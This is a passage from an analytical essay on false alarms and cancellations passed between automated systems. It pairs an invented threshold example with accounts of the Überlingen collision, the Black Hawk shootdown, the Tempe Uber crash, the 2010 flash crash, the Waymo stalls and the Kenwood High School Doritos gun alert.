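Suppose a false alarm does the mall 1 unit of harm, perhaps in lost staff time, and a missed attack does 2,000. The threshold for passing on a flag is then 1/2,001, or about 0.05%, so a flag with a 0.09% chance of being correct is passed on. But an armed stop also harms the person stopped. If that harm is 199 units, a false alarm does 200 units of harm in total, the threshold rises to 200/2,200, or about 9%, and the flag is not passed on. Two independent flags would raise the chance to 7.5%, which is still below the threshold.

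If the sender forwards every first flag across the whole city, it loses about 30,000 units to false alarms and avoids losing 54,000 to misses. The harmless people it flags lose nearly 6 million.

These figures are based on every forwarded flag ending in an armed stop. If later reviewers reject most flags, the expected harm shrinks. Once fewer than about 1 flag in 250 leads to a stop, forwarding at the 0.09% threshold is right even with the person's harm included. The mall can then defend its low threshold by pointing to the dispatcher. But that defence fails if the dispatcher assumes that the mall has already filtered its flags, the kind of reliance on others' checks that Sagan described.

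The comparison is also unfair to the mall in one respect, because it includes the harm to the shopper but counts only the mall's own losses from a missed attack, leaving out the far greater harm to the victims. If a missed attack were more than about 1,100 times as bad as an armed stop of a harmless person, forwarding the 0.09% flag would again be right. Some people would accept that ratio for a massacre, especially if most stops end with nothing worse than a fright. But acting on it would mean about 30,000 armed stops to reach 27 dangerous people, and the officers making those stops could not answer other calls.

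### Information cascades

A low threshold also affects how informative later flags are. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something of uncertain value. Each has a private signal that is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people did but not their signals. The first person follows her own signal. The second can work out what that signal was, and flips a coin if his own contradicts it. If both adopt, the third adopts even if her signal is against it, because the evidence from the other two outweighs it. Everyone after her is in the same position. This is an informational cascade, in which each person rationally ignores their own signal and copies the earlier choices.

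Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. Even with very weak signals, the chance that none has started after ten people is below 0.1%. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the paper's formulas give the crowd about a 75% chance of ending in the correct cascade. That is hardly better than the 70% for one person alone, although pooling the crowd's signals would almost certainly have given the right answer.

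The invented flags can produce the same pattern. Finding nothing is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10% / 99%, or about 0.1. At the mall's threshold of 0.05%, a second system that receives one flag and finds nothing itself calculates a probability of 0.009% and holds the flag back, so a flag it forwards shows that it found something. A third system that receives two independent flags and finds nothing still calculates 0.8%, so it forwards regardless of what it finds. A dispatcher who treats all three flags as independent findings calculates 88%, but the third adds no information, and the first two support only 7.5%.

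Unlike in data incest, the followers in the 1992 model know that copied decisions add nothing, so they do not grow more confident as the line gets longer. Cascades are therefore fragile, and a small piece of public news can reverse one. Lena's cancellation could have done this if it had reached anyone. The overconfidence comes from an outsider, here the dispatcher, who counts each follower as an independent witness.

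Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider the case where people can see earlier signals instead of earlier decisions. Contrary evidence then accumulates, and enough of it changes what people do. For the mall, this would mean sending the footage, the receipt and the welfare concern as separate items instead of a single verdict of "possibly armed".

Followers in the model see refusals as well as adoptions, but the feed in Lena's city carries only flags, so the systems receiving it can't see when others have checked her and found nothing. One such check would cut the odds of danger about tenfold, and two would cut them about a hundredfold.

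### Flags with different content

Not all real systems have a likelihood ratio of 90, and measured false-alarm rates differ widely between devices and places. The strength of a flag as evidence also depends on what it reports. The knife purchase is weak evidence on any day, since harmless people often buy kitchen knives, and the discount makes it weaker. The advertising data are also weak evidence because they fit everyone who works on Lena's street.

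The base rate is just as uncertain. One in 100,000 might be right for the whole city but too low for people who pace near an exit with a bag. An analyst may reasonably start from the rate for that narrower group, but must then leave the pacing out of the later flags, or it will be counted twice.

A later flag can also add new evidence. The mall's camera observed something that the home AI could not, and even with the allowance for tiredness, it raised the probability of danger from 0.09% to 0.8%. For an example of stronger evidence, suppose a camera shows a drawn knife in a person's hand, and that this is true of half of dangerous people at such a moment and one harmless person in a million. The likelihood ratio is 500,000, so that observation alone raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 83%. A rule that discounted every second report as a probable copy would discard this evidence. Government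 databases that copy one another's records present the opposite danger, because an error in the original can look like agreement among several agencies.

Finally, the threshold formula allows only two choices, forwarding the flag or holding it back. The mall could also have sent a guard to speak to Lena. That would have taken a few minutes and produced an observation that did not come from the feed. If she had been about to attack, it would also have put the guard in danger.

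## Official investigations of accidents between automated systems

The probabilities in Lena's case are invented, but real accidents involving aircraft, cars and trading programs leave recordings. Official investigators can often use these to work out, to the second, what each system did. In the clearest case, a mid-air collision in 2002, they found that either of two safety systems would probably have prevented the accident if the other had not acted at almost the same moment.

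### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane from Bergamo to Brussels were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. They collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, and all 71 people on the two planes died. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) led the inquiry.

Three systems were supposed to keep the planes apart. Air traffic controllers in Zurich, who handled that stretch of German airspace, had to keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or, normally, five nautical miles apart horizontally. Software on the ground warned the controllers of coming conflicts. Each plane also carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works without ground equipment. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach.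 According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, TCAS at that height warns the crew when 48 seconds remain, and at 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken order to climb or descend. The computers on the two planes coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The design assumes that both crews obey immediately, without asking the controller.

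The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives the following sequence.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both planes descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
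| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required distance, but the BFU concluded that it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The BFU also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The investigators found no sign of a fault in either TCAS unit. The version on board could reverse its orders, but only once the planes were more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. These two were descending together, so that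 never happened. The designers had included this condition to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots lose trust in the system.

The controller did not know that TCAS had given any orders. They were not sent to the ground automatically, so he depended on a radio call from the crew. The Boeing's crew made that call 23 seconds after receiving their order, because the frequency was busy and the captain was briefly alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory. Part of the call coincided with one on another frequency from an Airbus landing late at Friedrichshafen. By then the controller had turned to the Airbus. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend and believed he had solved the problem, much as the home AI carried on as though its cancellation had arrived.

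Several other defences failed or were unavailable that night. Technicians were reorganising the radar system, and in its reduced mode it did not display the visual conflict warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nobody had told the controller that the warning was off, and no indicator showed it. The main telephone line was also off and the backup was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict on his own equipment just over two minutes before the collision could not get through. The main line came back 55 seconds before impact, and the BFU thought it very probable that the Zurich controller ignored the ringing because nobody had reported the line repaired. An audible alarm sounded once in the control room 32 seconds before impact, but nobody heard it.

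One of the two controllers was resting, which the Swiss company's managers had tolerated during night shifts for years. The other controller was working at two desks, with radar screens set to different scales. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was ahead to their right when it was ahead to their left.

The right rule for conflicting orders already existed. Training objectives circulated in 1997 by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, advised pilots to follow TCAS over a controller (quoted in ICAO, 2002). But those objectives were in an attachment to a letter, while ICAO's main operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's judgement. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool, although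 another paragraph prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order. The Boeing's operator had based its training on clearer American guidance. The FAA therefore describes both crews as having followed their training before the collision.

A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when one Japan Air Lines crew obeyed a controller and another obeyed TCAS. The sudden evasive manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

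The remedy was to give TCAS priority over controllers. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes an urgent letter to governments in August 2002 and stronger operating procedures the following year. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* currently requires pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller has told them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, until the pilot reports that the manoeuvre is over, under a rule that predates the accident.

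ICAO gave TCAS orders priority over controllers' instructions because a controller may not know about the TCAS order, and the other plane is probably following the matching one. It did not base this priority on a claim that software generally makes better decisions than controllers.

The software took longer to change. A new version with more scope for reversals came out in 2008. In *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011), the European Commission put the risk of a mid-air collision with the old version at 2.7 per 100 million flight hours and called this unacceptable. It made the new version compulsory for larger aeroplanes from March 2012 but gave older aeroplanes until December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

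A rule to follow TCAS did not guarantee that pilots would obey it. David Learmount reported for FlightGlobal on a later incident in which a Boeing 767 pilot climbed on a controller's instruction although TCAS had ordered a descent. An Airbus pilot correctly climbed too, and the planes missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. The BFU had found that radio reports of TCAS orders can be delayed or lost, so it also recommended developing equipment to send the orders to controllers automatically. It asked the Swiss authorities for at least two controllers on duty at all times, an indicator showing when the conflict warning is off, and an audible alarm that continues until someone acknowledges it.

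### Identification failures over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The helicopters were carrying officers from four countries, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser as part of Operation Provide Comfort, which protected the Kurds after the Gulf War. All 26 people aboard died, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office.

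Automation played a smaller part in this accident. People made the final decision to shoot, after several technical and human checks had failed to show that the helicopters were friendly. The helicopters' transponders were supposed to answer coded electronic queries from the fighters. An AWACS radar plane tracked aircraft in the zone and directed the fighters. A daily schedule listed friendly flights, and the fighter pilots had to look at any unknown aircraft before shooting.

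Scott Snook, an American army officer and organisational researcher, reconstructed the failures in *Friendly Fire* (2000), and Leveson analysed them again in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The helicopters were using the transponder code for flights outside the zone, so their equipment did not respond to the fighters' first query. The lead pilot tried a second type of query and received a brief reply, then nothing. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the fighters. The fighter pilots' schedule did not list the helicopters' times or route. On the AWACS, one controller handled helicopters on their way to the zone and another handled fighters inside it. Mountains sometimes hid the helicopters from radar, and nobody on the AWACS warned the fighters that friendly helicopters were in the area.

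The lead pilot flew past two Black Hawks and mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds. His wingman reported seeing two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds.

The fighter pilots had no reply to the code, no flight on the schedule, no objection from the AWACS and then an apparent confirmation by eye. The first three results had a common cause, although all four must have looked to the pilots like separate pieces of evidence. The Army's helicopters had never been properly integrated into an operation that the Air Force ran, which left them with the wrong code, the wrong frequency and a vague entry in the schedule. Treating the three results as independent is the same mistake as counting one flag three times, except that the evidence here was missing information rather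 than positive reports.

Snook's explanation is "practical drift", in which each unit gradually adapts the written rules to its own daily work. This does no harm as long as the units rarely depend on one another. When they suddenly do, each wrongly expects the others to still follow the written rules. Leveson puts more weight on the command structure, in which several controllers had overlapping responsibilities and different pictures of the same airspace. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If drift is the main problem, somebody has to keep comparing practice with the rules. On Leveson's account, the units also needed clearer rules and better feedback from one another from the start.

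In 1994, defence secretary William Perry summarised the official findings as four failures: the pilots misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew did not intervene, the helicopters were poorly integrated into the task force, and the identification equipment did not work. The GAO found that the Air Force's accident board had concentrated on command and control problems.

The consequences listed in the GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998) fell on individuals. A court-martial acquitted one officer, and ten others received letters ranging from reprimand to counselling. In 1995 the Air Force's new chief of staff also barred several officers from flying duties for three years. The accident board's task was to gather and preserve evidence, which later disciplinary proceedings could use. By contrast, German law makes prevention the sole purpose of a BFU investigation and excludes the assignment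 of blame. That difference probably helps explain why the GAO report lists letters to individuals, while the BFU produced a long list of technical recommendations.

### The disabled brakes in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software, Volvo's built-in emergency braking, or the person in the driver's seat might have stopped the car.

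Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the official findings. It alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to keep false alarms from causing dangerous stops. Uber assumed that the operator would deal with a real emergency.

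The Volvo's factory emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber told Streetsblog USA that the two systems were incompatible. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recorded two more specific reasons. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the Volvo's brake unit had no way to decide which command took priority if both systems issued one. Uber avoided a conflict between two controllers by disabling one of them. In Volvo's later simulations of the crash, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Those are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that disabling the system removed substantial protection.

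The operator was watching a video on a phone. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). The second person's main job had been to record data, but that person might also have noticed the phone.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators, and Arizona's lack of oversight. Naming the operator first is defensible, since an attentive driver would very likely have seen the pedestrian, Herzberg, in time. But Uber's whole safety arrangement relied on the operator's attention while giving the operator almost nothing to do for long periods, which makes inattention predictable.

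Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on during tests, and removed the one-second delay. It told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB (2019) also sent recommendations to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. The first, according to NHTSA's reply (2020), was to require companies testing such cars to submit a safety assessment, which had until then been voluntary.

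### A feedback loop in the futures market

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down more than 4% when they fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered most of that further loss almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

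At 2:32 in the afternoon, a fund company that wanted protection against falling prices started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much, were among the first buyers. They soon began to sell too, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded about 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

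This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. It used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. As with data incest in a sensor network, the program could not distinguish new demand from trading caused by its own sales.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The crisis continued in individual shares, where many trading firms' programs stopped automatically after large price moves so that staff could check the data. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers, and some sales went through at placeholder prices as low as one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away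 from those of a few minutes before.

The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on the fund because the order made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and the program sold more than half of the contracts while the market was rising. *The Flash Crash* (2017), a study of the trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which created a false impression of supply. He pleaded guilty the following year. The CFTC held that his orders had contributed to the imbalance, but the joint report had not mentioned him, and several economists doubt that he played a large part.

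The size of the fund's sale, Sarao's orders and nervous trading over Greek debt could all have contributed, and the same sale on a calmer day might have gone unnoticed. Evidence that feedback between volume and selling occurred does not prove that it was the main cause.

Regulators could adopt remedies without settling the dispute. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013, moving price bands began to replace these pauses. Trades cannot take place outside the band, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, which had not been reached in 2010, and prohibited the placeholder quotes.

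The new pauses have had the kind of side effects Perrow warned about. On 24 August 2015, they halted trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other, which is hard when trading in either is halted.

### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

The harm in San Francisco was much smaller and resulted from caution. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 customers and put traffic signals out across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or in the dark junctions and blocked other traffic. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the streets. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

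According to Waymo's account, published three days later, its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California requires of human drivers. In some cases a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its plan is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some remained stopped until they received a response. Waymo said it had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller.

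It is sensible for one car at a broken signal to stop and ask a person for help. This works across a fleet only if the cars seldom need help at the same time, and a power cut makes them all need it together. The dispatcher in Lena's city has the same weakness. A review that catches most false alarms on an ordinary day may fail when a storm, a rumour or a faulty update sets off hundreds of flags at once.

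Waymo announced an update that would give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for a human check. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but the cars would also cross with fewer human checks when pedestrians and other drivers may behave unpredictably. A member of the city's Board of Supervisors called for a hearing, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for the service, said it was looking into the stalls.

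The company itself provided the explanation of the cause, so it is weaker evidence than the BFU's reconstruction from independent recordings. The figure of 7,000 successful crossings is also hard to interpret without the number that failed.

### Priority, information and stopping

| Case | Was there a priority rule? | Did the parties share a picture? | Was there a working stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
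| Überlingen | Yes, but manuals contradicted it | No; the controller did not know of the TCAS orders | No; the alarm went unheard and TCAS could not reverse |
| Black Hawks | On paper, the AWACS directed the fighters | No; codes, radio frequencies and schedules differed | The AWACS crew could have intervened but did not |
| Tempe | No; the brake unit could not rank two commands | No; Uber's software relied on an operator who was not watching | No; the factory braking was off |
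| Flash crash | None among traders, but the exchange could halt them all | Prices and volumes, but not who was selling or why | Yes for the futures, not for individual shares |
| San Francisco | Yes, the four-way stop | Partly; the cars lacked information about the power cut | Yes, but the stopped cars blocked the road |

None of the five groups had a full shared picture, but most of the missing items were small and specific. The Zurich controller needed to know that TCAS had issued an order and that his conflict warning was off. The fighter pilots needed to know that two friendly helicopters were in the zone. Sharing these facts did not require merging databases. In Lena's case, the equivalent is the cancellation, a short message the mall could have received without learning anything more about her sleep.

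A priority rule helps most when two orders conflict and someone must choose within seconds. Aviation could give the collision-avoidance system TCAS priority over air traffic controllers because TCAS coordinates its orders between the planes and because no competing interest weighs against avoiding a collision. No similar rule is safe for conflicts between flags and cancellations, because a dangerous person can also cancel.

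Stopping is safe only in some settings. A market can pause for five seconds with little harm, but an aircraft in flight cannot pause at all, and a taxi that stops in a junction becomes an obstacle. Armed police on their way to a mall can usually pause too, waiting outside for a minute while somebody checks the request, unless shots have been reported.

Five accidents are too few to rank these remedies, and they are not a random sample. Investigators study disasters, so the cases leave out times when a contradictory manual or a missing alarm did no harm. According to ICAO, TCAS has also prevented collisions in numerous encounters, so Überlingen alone is a poor guide to its value.

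The comparison with Lena's city is weaker still. These systems controlled aircraft, cars or trades, and in most cases one regulator or commander could impose a remedy on everyone involved. ICAO could set the order of priority for airlines worldwide, but nobody has that authority over a home AI, a retailer, a mall and a security agency together. Investigators could also establish the facts that mattered, such as a plane's height or the time of a trade, but they could not use a recorder to establish whether a tired woman with a box of knives intends harm.

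The Black Hawk case is closest to that kind of judgement, because the fighter pilots had to decide whether strangers were enemies, using signals that other people had set up. But the pilots were identifying a type of aircraft, which is different from inferring one person's intentions from her sleep, her shopping and the street where she works.

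## The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School, 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police with drawn guns detained four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Camera software had flagged one of them as possibly holding a gun, but he had a bag of Doritos. Three officials had looked at the picture and cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. This case is closer to Lena's than any accident in the official investigations, because in both the alarm was about whether a stranger was dangerous, and somebody had withdrawn it in time.

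### From the alert to the arrival of police

The software, Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches images from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, if the software's score passes a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff check the image and forward it to the school district. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety then either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it, after which nobody should act on it. Other administrators and staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

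The district published most of the times listed below. The 6:30 and 7:21 entries come from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:30 | Taki Allen, aged 16, and three friends wait for a ride home after football practice |
| 7:04 | Omnilert sends an alert about Allen |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
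| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a "suspicious person with a weapon" |

At least six police cars came, according to the lawsuit. Officers ordered the teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and found no gun. The students allege that officers searched all four of them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, which draws on body-camera footage, mentions a search of only one. CBS also places the cancellation after the search. That order is almost certainly wrong, because the district, Omnilert and the students suing them agree that officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes.

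Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the county police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on the state's investigation. An automatic cancellation notice went to the same people, whereas Lena's cancellation reached nobody. According to the lawsuit, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. The cancellation notice did not follow that route, and the screenshot could not update to show that the alert had been cancelled.

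The precinct therefore received what looked like a new report from a fellow officer. The dispatch went ahead even though ten people in the same department had been told that the alert was cancelled and a police sergeant had helped to cancel it. A cancellation evidently has to reach the person who sends out the cars, not just others in the same organisation.

The principal may also have expressed doubt that was lost as her message was passed on. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that she told the resource officer the object "might not" be a weapon. If this second-hand account is accurate, her uncertain message became a firm report of an armed person within six minutes.

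### The Inspector General's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints. Some people alleged that the software was ineffective, and others that it targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. The office sent its findings to the district in November 2025.

The report attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip or pocket, according to The Baltimore Banner. It concluded that the software had not reacted to the chip bag as such. Matthews adds that the object's reflective properties contributed. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting had made the bag look like a gun. Allen, who saw the picture when police showed it to him, told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined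 to share the image, citing its privacy policy, so it is hard for an outsider to settle the disagreement. If the investigators are right, training the software on more pictures of snack packets would probably not prevent the next such alert, because many harmless objects can stick out of a hand at that angle.

Omnilert's monitoring staff forwarded the image, and the three officials who reviewed the same event rejected it. The staff may have been careless, or they may have had a different task from the officials. In a 2026 statement to WMAR-2 News for *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Omnilert said it forwards anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That policy leaves the harder decision to the district, which is reasonable as long as everyone else waits for the district to decide.

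The principal did not wait, and investigators examined how she missed the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message on her phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand could cause a user to overlook the text message cancelling the alert. She told them she noticed that message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The order in which she tried to reach the safety staff and contacted the resource officer matters, but it is unclear from the quoted passage.

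Investigators also heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody supplied attendance records. They found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and that nobody had received individual training. UA.News, summarising Ars Technica, reports that the principal had no Omnilert training. According to WMAR-2 News, investigators also found that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved. So even if the principal had noticed the cancellation at 7:18, she would have had to find someone in the police who could recall the cars.

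The Inspector General recommended that the safety office review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that school executives and county police train on the procedure twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

An app that shows an alert's current status would help a principal who opens the alert late, but it wouldn't update a screenshot already on someone else's phone. The students' lawyers address that problem in *Omnilert*, a web page about the case from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. They want the dispatch system to log cancellations automatically, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. These proposals are close to the rule for the police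 dispatcher in the analysis of Lena's morning, and they need the same exception for direct evidence of violence.

Delaying the awareness messages until the reviewers have decided would be simpler still. At Kenwood the delay would have been about two minutes, and the principal would never have received an active alert. In a real attack, however, she might have needed those two minutes to get students indoors.

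### What the 1% figure measures

The Inspector General's office found that the monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both percentages apply to the same alerts, then out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than 4 led to a police call.

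The students allege that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives, citing the Inspector General's report. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* even presents the 99% rate as the Inspector General's own finding. But Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A student with a realistic toy gun is usually no danger to anyone, so an alert about him is a false alarm in the sense used for Lena, but it is not a recognition error, because software that looks for gun-shaped objects ought to flag a replica. The 1% figure therefore shows how rarely an alert called for police. The share of alerts in which the software mistook some other object for a gun must be lower than 99%, but how much lower is unknown without a count of the replicas.

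The distinction matters little to a dispatcher, who needs to know how likely a forwarded alert is to need armed officers. On these figures, the chance is less than 1 in 100 before anyone in the district has looked at the picture. According to the lawsuit, the software gave the picture of Allen a 90% probability of showing a gun. Alerts with such high scores may be more reliable than average, and some may show replicas. Even so, someone who read "90%" as the chance that a student was armed would probably have been far off, unless somebody had already corrected the score for the base rate.

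The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. That averages about one every two weeks for each of the district's 165 schools. At that rate, a principal could see enough alerts to expect most of them to be false but too few to become practised at handling them.

Sources also disagree about the size of the system. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) reported 7,000 cameras, and the district still said "over 7,000" in October 2025. The Inspector General counted 9,500. The district may have added cameras, or it and the Inspector General may have counted different things. The higher number would lower the rate of alerts per camera by about a quarter but would not change the share of alerts that needed police.

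None of these figures measures how often what happened to Allen occurs. The district received thousands of alerts in two years, and reporters and investigators examined this one because it ended with guns drawn. This case proves that a cancelled alert can still bring armed police, even when the reviewers do their job promptly. Estimating how often that happens would require matching every cancelled alert against police dispatch records. Matthews reports that investigators found weaknesses that allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as possible active threats, but gives no count of other cases.

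Kenwood also only partly matches Lena's city. It involved one automated system, which had no shopping, sleep or location data about anyone. After 7:06, people relayed all the information themselves, by message and telephone. The case is good evidence that a cancellation can become separated from its alert when people pass it on, but it cannot show whether four systems exchanging data directly would do better or worse. Software could be built to send the cancellation with the alert every time. Direct exchange would also remove the chance each person in the Kenwood chain had to look at the picture again and see a bag of chips.

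### The dispute over fault and bias

Omnilert and the district both defended the system in 2025. Omnilert said that it "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. Myriam Rogers, then the superintendent, said much the same. This is a fair description of the first two minutes, but the district had also set the system up to send active alerts to people who had no authority to judge them. County councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief, asked how officers had come to point guns at a child over a bag of Doritos. After a review, he commended both the district and the police. He said they had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but his statement gave no details.

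Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects racial bias. Allen and the three friends who were with him are Black. The Inspector General's office found that the software "did not show any bias", reasoning that it does not consider a person's race or gender and responds only to a moving object. That rules out deliberate sorting by race, but software that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with some people than with others, for instance if skin tone and lighting affect how clearly an object stands out from a hand. Comparing false alerts for Black and white students under similar conditions would test for this, but the press accounts of the investigation mention no such comparison.

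Davis also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the boys had been white. It might be possible to answer that from records of which alerts each principal reported, and about whom, but not from a finding about software or from a single incident.

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials in the county's circuit court. They allege unlawful searches and seizures, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They also allege that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not review it before drawing their guns. One officer, as he left, allegedly thanked the students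 for not running away, because that "would have been a real problem".

What the principal knew and expected is likely to be contested. Engel says the principal overrode the cancellation, which suggests she knew about it. The district says she did not know, and the Inspector General's account supports the district on this point. The complaint quotes text messages sent after the search. The resource officer told her it had been a bag of chips, and she replied with laughter and "thanks for checking". The students present the exchange as callous. It may also suggest that she wanted somebody to take a look and did not expect an armed response, though that would not excuse her failure to confirm that the alert was still active.

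The students want damages and an order barring the county's schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. Omnilert apologised for what the students had gone through, said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", and promised to respond in court. No court had ruled on the allegations when the press reported the filing.

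### The missed gun at Antioch High School

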